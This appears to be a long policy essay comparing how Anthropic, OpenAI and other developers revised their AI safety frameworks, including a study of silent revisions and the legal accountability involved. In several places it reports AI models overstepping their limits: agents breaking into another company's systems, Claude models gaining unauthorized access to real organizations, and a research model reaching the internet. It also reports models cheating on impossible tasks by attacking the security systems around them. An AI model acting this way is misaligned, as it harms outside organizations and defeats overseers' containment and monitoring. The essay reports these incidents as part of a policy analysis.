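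RAND's remark concerns only its fifth level, and doesn't show that the fourth is also impossible. Yet in version 3.0, Anthropic turned the fourth level into an industry recommendation too. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability threshold.

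Karnofsky's general reply, as Zvi summarizes it, is that a company knows too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely, and may regret them. That is a good argument against fixing a technical standard years in advance, but a poor one against requiring the board to approve a release, because changes in technology are unlikely to make that requirement a bad idea.

Under its old policy, Anthropic would wait until its safeguards were ready, so unready safeguards weren't enough to justify dropping the pause. Anthropic also had to argue that waiting would be useless or harmful.

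### Would pausing alone help?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research, and that less careful developers then take the lead.

Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but see two drawbacks in Anthropic's solution. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. If Anthropic instead publishes a report in which it concludes that the risk is unacceptable but justifies going ahead, that won't have the same effect. Other companies, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, may copy the weaker promise without copying the new reports.

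Zvi objects that Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold. Under the second version, it could relax its safeguards only when another developer had crossed the threshold or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk. That argument is reasonable for a company in third place but not for the leader, because nobody else has built the dangerous model yet, and by early 2026 Zvi thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead. Version 3.0 requires more of Anthropic when it has a clear lead, but in a close race Anthropic can nearly always say that its lead isn't clear.

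Karnofsky replied that things might be different "if there were strong and broad political will" to treat AI like nuclear power. His critics answered that Anthropic's leaders had done too little to create that will. Williams and Freund also thought a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it. This criticism was fairer in March than it is now, because Anthropic published policy proposals in June and its chief executive has called for laws to control the pace of AI development.

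### The incentive to underrate a model

If a test result can be read in two ways, and one reading would require the company to stop training for two years, the people who write the assessment have a strong reason to prefer the other. Anthropic's old policy put its own staff in this position, and the incentive grew as its models approached thresholds with more serious consequences for the company.

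Any rule with a penalty also gives people a reason to hide violations. Restaurants have a reason to hide mice, for example, so cities keep their hygiene rules and send inspectors. Anthropic could similarly have kept the pause and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, version 3.0 requires an independent review of a Risk Report only if the model is both "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the subject of a report from which Anthropic has removed a significant part before publication. Anthropic argued that no established organization could do more than this. In October, it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which is at least a partial solution.

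Zvi makes a different objection. Karnofsky disliked that people treated the old promises as fixed, so that any loosening looked dishonorable. Zvi argues that the prospect of public anger gave the promises their force, since no court or regulator was going to enforce them.

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly and explain why. The second would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. Williams and Freund prefer the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. But an open policy doesn't remove the incentive to understate a model's risk, because a company that reports a high risk still has to face its customers, regulators and the press.

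### What Anthropic could have foreseen

Some of these difficulties were visible in 2023. Anthropic says it recognized from the start that it would find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. The incentive to underrate a model was also predictable, because it exists whenever a company applies an expensive rule to itself, however AI develops.

The ambiguity was harder to foresee. Anthropic knew it couldn't yet define the higher levels, but it ran into trouble with biology, where it had defined the next level in detail. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Zvi reproduces, said choosing sharp thresholds years in advance had proved extremely hard.

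Anthropic's hopes for other companies and governments came partly true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish them. But the US government became more interested in competition than in safety. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, wrote, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". The original hope was reasonable, since governments were more open to strict rules in 2023. But even without predicting that they would lose interest, Anthropic could have treated this as possible and said what it would do in that case. The 2023 escape clause covered a reckless bad actor but not an ordinary race between fairly careful companies.

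It is also unclear how much the failed forecasts caused the change. Thomas recalled that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, four months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic therefore doubted the design before it had much experience running the stricter safeguards. Kaplan's remarks also suggest that competition mattered at least as much as ambiguous tests.

Version 3.0 may also contain a bad forecast. The previous version listed cyberattacks as a capability Anthropic was still assessing, but Anthropic removed them in February 2026 without giving a reason. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer thought cyberattacks were likely to cause a catastrophe. In July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real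 organizations during badly configured tests. A month later, cyberattacks became the first area in which an OpenAI model reached OpenAI's highest danger level.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but its staff encouraged people to treat the pause as a firm promise. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Thomas conceded that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound firmer than they should have.

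Listeners could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was bound, so it did make a commitment, and people relied on it. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for having made it. Zvi takes a similar view, and credits Anthropic for announcing the change before a model made the decision unavoidable.

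### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Under the framework, a model that reaches "Critical", the level above "High", needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

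An escape clause in the 2025 revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Anthropic's 2024 clause was looser because it applied even when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. Outsiders can usually see a release, but they would have to take Anthropic's word for what a rival was about to do.

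OpenAI did not use this clause when its own condition was met in August 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The question was already urgent because some of OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company's systems during a security test.

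| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise its framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
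| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 28 | Published guidelines for safety cases |
| November 18 | Described its safeguards from training to release |
| November 30 | Proposed shared limits for all developers |

At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI could and did continue Astra work that met the new security rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the requirement a little more strongly, as a commitment to pause development. It also reports that the pause was the first time the company had stopped any development because of safety concerns.

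The slowdown still cost OpenAI something. Many Astra projects waited while engineers moved them to more isolated computers. OpenAI also began to monitor more of its models' activity, which added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it was watching. (The Next Web calls this "a fifth of the machine", but the figure doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing.)

The if-then commitment explains only part of OpenAI's response. It accounts for the restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI announced the day after concluding that the model might be Critical. The two-week training pause had more to do with the break-in. OpenAI said it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems, and the pause covered models other than Astra. A company with no framework might have done the same after such an embarrassing failure.

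### How clear was the threshold?

OpenAI's doubt about Astra lasted 25 days, while Anthropic's doubt about biology had lasted more than nine months when it published version 3.0. Much of the difference comes from the subject matter, because testers can run an attack on a computer and see whether it works. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the machine when someone opened a file. Finding out whether a model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus takes a laboratory, volunteers and a lot of time. Anthropic was therefore right that it is hard to judge whether a model has reached a biological threshold, but this is less of a problem for some other dangers.

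It was harder to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the company's previous model. OpenAI has other defences against requests that get past the model, and it initially limited the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did.

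These are large improvements, but the framework doesn't specify a sufficient refusal rate. OpenAI chose the tests, ran most of them and decided, 25 days after its first warning and two days before the release, that the results were good enough. Commercial pressure may have influenced that decision, and outsiders have no required rate to check it against.

### A framework that no longer fitted

The break-in revealed a gap in the framework, which required special safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, and it had no part in the incident, so the models responsible were below that level. OpenAI had assumed that a model that did serious damage during testing would already have crossed the Critical threshold.

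OpenAI had also underestimated the model involved. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said this was why the company had not been monitoring it, according to The Next Web, and added that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". If-then commitments depend on such estimates, because a company has to know roughly how dangerous a model is before it can decide how closely to watch it.

On August 18, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, and that it would involve outside organizations in developing it. In July, OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

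In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. No model had crossed a new threshold, so OpenAI was responding to a containment failure rather than carrying out an if-then commitment.

During this pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough to use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. OpenAI wanted to require safety documentation before any frontier model continued reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

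OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, is more concrete. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. These measures directly address what went wrong in the summer. They apply whatever the model's rating, so they should still work when OpenAI underestimates a model.

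Neither document replaces the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't replace it either. OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, before these events, to explain how it complies with new laws. As of December 5, more than three months after announcing the revision, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. The old thresholds still apply, though the company has said they aren't enough.

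### Changing a condition before or after it applies

Anthropic loosened its condition before it had to stop, while OpenAI met its condition, acted on it, and then decided that the framework was out of date. The two companies faced very different delays, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI keeps its promises better. OpenAI needed about four weeks to go from its first warning to a release, whereas Anthropic was worried about safeguards that might take years and require a government's help. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have waited a year or used its escape clause.

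OpenAI's experience weakens the claim that a company can't pause alone without falling behind. It paused some training twice in about two months and was still one of the leading developers at the end of the year. It also accepted at least a small setback in August, contrary to the pattern that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described when commenting on Anthropic's change. He said that when AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due".

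Anthropic delayed training its next model, which showed that a company can slow down without having promised to. Zvi had said in the spring that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice. It's unclear whether this delay, of six weeks or more, qualifies. He had also written that he had more hope for companies that take a stand now than for companies that promise to take one later, and both this delay and OpenAI's second pause fit that view. However, rivals and regulators can't plan around a pause that depends on what a company's leaders decide at the time.

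An early revision gives people time to object, and Anthropic used its notice period well by explaining its reasons in detail. But Anthropic had to guess which parts of the policy would fail. OpenAI has better evidence for its revision, because it knows that its monitoring missed a dangerous model and that its highest threshold came too late to prevent the break-in. But because it waited, OpenAI now has to write its new rules while training the models they are supposed to govern.

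Both companies now want rules that would bind their competitors too. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published the same month, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements.

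On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that all developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that nobody pass a limit without first showing that adequate safeguards are in place. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it resembles the recommendations that Anthropic separated from its own promises in February.

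OpenAI suggests using perplexity, among other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Unlike the biology tests, measuring perplexity gives a precise answer within hours. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and two models with the same score might behave very differently with access to a network.

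According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the first limit should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Until OpenAI specifies both, its rivals can't tell what they would be agreeing to.

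## Whether outsiders can see what changed

Anthropic told people that it was dropping its promise to pause, so they could object. A company can also weaken a promise without telling anyone. Suppose the company with the automated chemist promises that outside experts "will" test every version before release, and two years later changes "will" to "may". An auditor who doesn't know about the edit and compares the company's conduct with its current policy will find no violation, even if no outsider has tested anything.

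Anyone with both versions of a safety framework can find what changed, but these documents can run to dozens of pages and few people compare them line by line. Most readers rely on the company's own account, usually a changelog or a blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those readers miss.

### How the study worked

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve companies' safety frameworks (43 files), nine related documents, and whatever the companies had published about each revision. Seven of the companies had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

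The study counts any statement that commits a company to a practice, even weakly, such as "we may consult outside experts". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. Zhu recorded whether each material change strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added a commitment. A change that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others counted as a weakening.

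Zhu then classified each change by what a reader would learn from the company's account alone. A change is "announced" if the reader would learn that this specific commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partly announced" if the company mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying how it changed. It is "silent" if the company published an account but left the change out.

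Microsoft, for example, used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It partly announced this change. From the changelog entry, "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", a reader would learn that the schedule had changed but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

The study gives two rates, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a partial announcement is good enough:

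- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy contained 86 material changes, the most in any revision Zhu traced.

| Coding | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training until its security was good enough |
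| Partly announced | 31 | It dropped a rule that triggered new tests after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of improvements. It announced a schedule for its new Risk Reports, but not that the old rule had gone |
| Silent | 27 | It stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |

The strict rate is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 31%.

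In an account of about 14,000 words, Anthropic explained at length why it no longer thought it could pause alone, but it described the changes by theme and did not list them. It stopped promising to keep the list that had included cyberattacks. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and did not direct readers of the account to it.

Zhu's coding was fairly generous to Anthropic. The old policy included a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances, and Anthropic never mentioned removing that promise. Zhu still counted the removal as announced, because Anthropic had said it was replacing its hardest unilateral promises as a group.

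### The results for all the companies

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
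| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The large revisions don't account for the result, since a simple average across the eight revisions gives a strict rate of 66% and a lenient rate of 31%. The choice of unit affects the rates more. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

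For about a third of the changes, a reader knew roughly where to look but not what had changed. A regulator with both documents could work that out in a few hours, but a journalist covering the revision on the day it came out probably couldn't.

The other four pairs in the study belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Zhu therefore gave xAI no rate and left its 88 material changes out of the totals, which means a company can avoid a bad score by explaining nothing. If those changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

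The strict rate had little to do with the number of words in a company's account, but it tended to be lower when the account listed more separate items. Eight revisions are too few to be sure of either pattern. In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it, but these are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

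A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion, does let outsiders see what changed. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. A reader with only Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed one of these changes and learned of another without learning its direction. But readers of a redline must work out for themselves which edits matter and sometimes the direction of the change.

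### Were weakenings harder to see?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That count treats mixed changes as weakenings; without them, the share is 70%. Both figures exclude 173 new commitments. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower the 75% to 48%, but that would be too generous to the companies because some of the new commitments require very little of them.

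Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings on the strict measure, at 70% against 52%. On the lenient measure the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings, but they were less specific about the weakenings they did mention than about the strengthenings.

Much of the gap comes from Google DeepMind, which in its two revisions fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. Zhu reports that the gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but some of them include very few cases. OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings, and Anthropic's version 3.0 had four.

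None of this shows why a company left a deletion out of its changelog. The person who writes the changelog may have spent months on a new feature and want to describe it, and may not think of a deleted clause as news. A company that wanted to hide its retreats would leave much the same record. Zhu uses "silent" only to describe what a reader can see, not to accuse anyone of concealment.

### How far to trust the coding

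Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. Zhu had the model repeat the work three times and reread the 249 rows on which any repeat disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model then coded those rows without seeing the earlier answers, and Zhu settled the remaining differences.

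This rechecking lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Most of that drop came from changes that Zhu first classified as silent but later decided the companies had vaguely mentioned. The 30% figure therefore depends heavily on how vague a mention can be and still count.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on the labels announced, partly announced and silent was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was between announced and partly announced. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so another coder might well shift the result by several points but would probably not overturn it.

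All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. That isn't evidence of bias, but comparing Claude models with one another won't reveal any blind spot they share. Zhu has published the documents and the coding sheet, so other people can check the work by hand.

### What the edits looked like

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 (2025), the model must have "been used" this way, and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

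The company removed the number, the fixed period for comparison and the word "can". Removing "can" may matter most, because a threshold meant to give warning now applies only after the acceleration has happened. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) told readers in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

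The number was only an example, and deleting an example is not a material change under Zhu's rules, so it is fair to object to making too much of it. The other two deletions are still enough to make this change material. Google DeepMind may have decided that nobody can measure the speed of AI progress precisely enough to use a figure. That would be a good reason for removing the number, but the company gave no reason.

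The number in the old wording would have been useful by late 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. If Google were moving equally fast, an outsider could have used the old wording to argue that Google was at or near the threshold. Under the new wording, Google decides what counts as "substantial" and which years set the historical rate.

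Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, did not restore the number. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, describes it as an improvement in other ways and praises its new set of lower thresholds and higher security standard. The framework also included a list of changes for the first time. The six-item list omits one small retreat. Google DeepMind used to promise to update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 the company promises only to review it.

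Meta narrowed the scope of its *Frontier AI Framework* without changing the version number. Version 1.1 originally covered future models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file with another version 1.1 that covered only models that exceed them, so a new model that equaled the best existing one no longer qualified. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spelling, and the only two material ones were in Meta's file.

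xAI also dropped a number. Its framework of December 2025 required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, before release. That is a low bar, but anyone could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with general language about whether a risk is acceptable.

### When a weaker clause doesn't mean weaker safety

In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and listed the change in its changelog. The old rule also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one allows release only after Meta has shown that its safeguards achieve this. Despite the new wording, the practical difference may be small if Meta always meant to release such models once it had made them safer.

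Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the company's new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* "more rigorous", and some evidence supports this. Zhu counted 57 new commitments, and the framework covers loss of control as well as the two older categories of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has thresholds for five kinds of danger, up from three in the 2025 version, although Microsoft now reviews the framework less often.

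A company may also do more or less than it promises. It might delete a detailed testing rule because its engineers have found a better test, and never publish the new one. Counting changed clauses can't detect this, and it gives a trivial weakening the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause.

Zhu's study also doesn't show which edits followed a failed forecast, because it records whether a company disclosed a change, not what caused it. Microsoft, for example, attributed its slower schedule to regulation. When a company announces a change, outsiders can at least compare its stated reason with what it had forecast and what then happened, but they can't do this when a company makes a change silently, because it gives no reason.

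### Scoring the whole framework

Another way to detect a retreat is to score each version of a framework against a fixed standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organization, did this for the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored a firm promise higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

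Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard is deliberately demanding, and no company could easily get near 100%. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could do much better without inventing anything. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

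Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the assessment, and several of their scores fell as a result.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Where the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts test its safeguards | xAI "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks on safeguards |
| xAI | It notifies law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement | Emergency procedures, sharing information |
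| Google DeepMind | New tests and threat models "will" lead to updated safety arguments | It "may" update them if it thinks this necessary | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee decisions | "Appropriate governance function" | Independent advice and challenge |
| Google DeepMind | No allowance for rivals' conduct | It may consider whether rivals' models already pose a similar risk | Defining acceptable risk |

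xAI released Grok 4 between the draft and final versions of its framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version no longer contained those thresholds. xAI had not formally broken a rule, since the draft covered only future models, but someone who read only the final version would not know that the thresholds had existed.

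Zhu and Stelling et al. agree that xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording, and that outsiders need a record of changes to tell learning from backsliding. Their findings on these two companies are not fully independent, because Zhu used some of the same examples to set the coding rules.

Stelling and colleagues differ more from Zhu over Anthropic's version 3.0. They present it as proof that a company can revise its framework openly, since Anthropic explained in detail that it was dropping its commitment to pause. Zhu found that Anthropic had not clearly identified two-thirds of the changes. Both are right, because Anthropic explained its most important change very well but hardly explained many of the others.

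Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic has since replaced that version and dropped promises that counted toward the score, so the 34% should not be quoted as a score for the current policy.

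## Who can hold an AI organization to account

An outsider who discovers that a company has weakened a safety promise may be unable to do anything about it. In "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor must answer to. The forum needs information about what the actor did, the actor has to explain itself, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

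Suppose the company with the automated chemist skips its promised outside test. A newspaper that finds out can print the story, but it can't make the company answer questions or stop selling the product. A regulator with the power to stop sales won't know to use it unless someone reports that the test was skipped.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Bovens's definition to rate several ways of governing AI. It rates American regulation of medical devices that use AI as strong on accountability, though the ratings are one person's judgment. Manufacturers have to submit evidence before they sell a device, advisory committees can question that evidence, and the Food and Drug Administration can order a recall or withdraw the device's authorization. A developer of general AI models doesn't need this kind of authorization to release a model.

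### Who can complete the sequence

| Forum | Information | Explanation | Judgment | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop paying |
| Charity regulators | Yes | Yes | Partly | Negotiate terms or sue |
| Courts | Only what the parties bring | Yes | Yes, if someone with the right to sue does so in time | Orders, damages, penalties |
| Legislators | Yes, if they use a subpoena | Yes, at hearings | Yes | A new law |
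| Employees | Partly | Partly | Yes | Protest, resign, report to the authorities |
| Investors | Partly | Large investors can insist | Yes | Sell, vote or sue |
| The public | What the company publishes | No | Yes | Bad publicity, lost customers, votes |

Funders can act most directly, by cutting funding, as they did after the ALPAC and Lighthill reports. Charity regulators can win substantial concessions by negotiating, as California's agreement with OpenAI shows, but they need a court to force an unwilling charity to do anything. Courts have the strongest powers but depend on someone bringing a case, and Elon Musk brought his against OpenAI too late.

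Legislators often have powers they don't use. When several senators wrote to OpenAI in 2024 to ask about its promise to devote computing power to safety, the company replied without giving figures. The letter couldn't compel the company to provide them, but a Senate committee could have subpoenaed them.

Employees can hold a company to account because they know more than any other group in the table and can do serious damage by leaving, but they won't necessarily do so for the things the public cares about. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within days. They were overruling the board that was legally responsible for OpenAI's mission, and many of them owned shares that the crisis had put at risk.

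The same is true of investors, who may well be more upset when a company keeps an expensive safety promise than when it drops one.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the 16 companies kept them.

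The commitments had no test for success, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. One commitment, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company scored a point for each indicator it had met, based on its own public documents up to the end of 2024 and not on press reports or leaks.

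The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13%, or four points, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The 16 companies together earned 8 of 48 possible points, an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored nothing. Some of those companies largely don't develop models, so the commitment fit them poorly.

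A zero on this rubric means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company that has excellent security but discloses nothing about it would score the same as one that leaves its model weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and there are good reasons not to describe security measures in detail. A point is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on documents the company wrote. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed the company's behavior, since it may have promised what it was already doing.

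For nearly half of the indicators, the public couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their promises, and the White House had set up no way to find out. The 53% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of their promises the companies kept.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Three sets of rules now cover changes to safety frameworks.

| | When a framework changes | Can breaking the framework lead to a penalty? | Maximum penalty |
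|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Give the EU's AI Office the new version, with a changelog saying what changed and why | Only if the company also breaches the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

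California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks either duty or misleads people about whether it is following the framework. This power is unusual because it lets the state enforce promises that the company wrote for itself.

SB 53 doesn't punish a company for weakening its safety commitments. Suppose a company's safety framework requires an outside test before it releases a model. The company could delete that rule on March 1, release the model without the test on March 2, and publish the new framework with a justification on March 30. That release would have broken the law under the old framework, but it is probably legal because the company changed the framework a day earlier. The attorney general can check that the company published a justification,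 but the law doesn't require the justification to be sound.

New York passed a different bill, then amended it to follow California's closely. The law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

The EU Code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Companies send the changelog to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary of the framework. A company that breaks its own framework hasn't necessarily broken the Act, but it may have trouble showing that it is managing serious risks, as the Act requires. The EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

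Penalties vary widely. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of $20 billion a year. A $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of that revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million.

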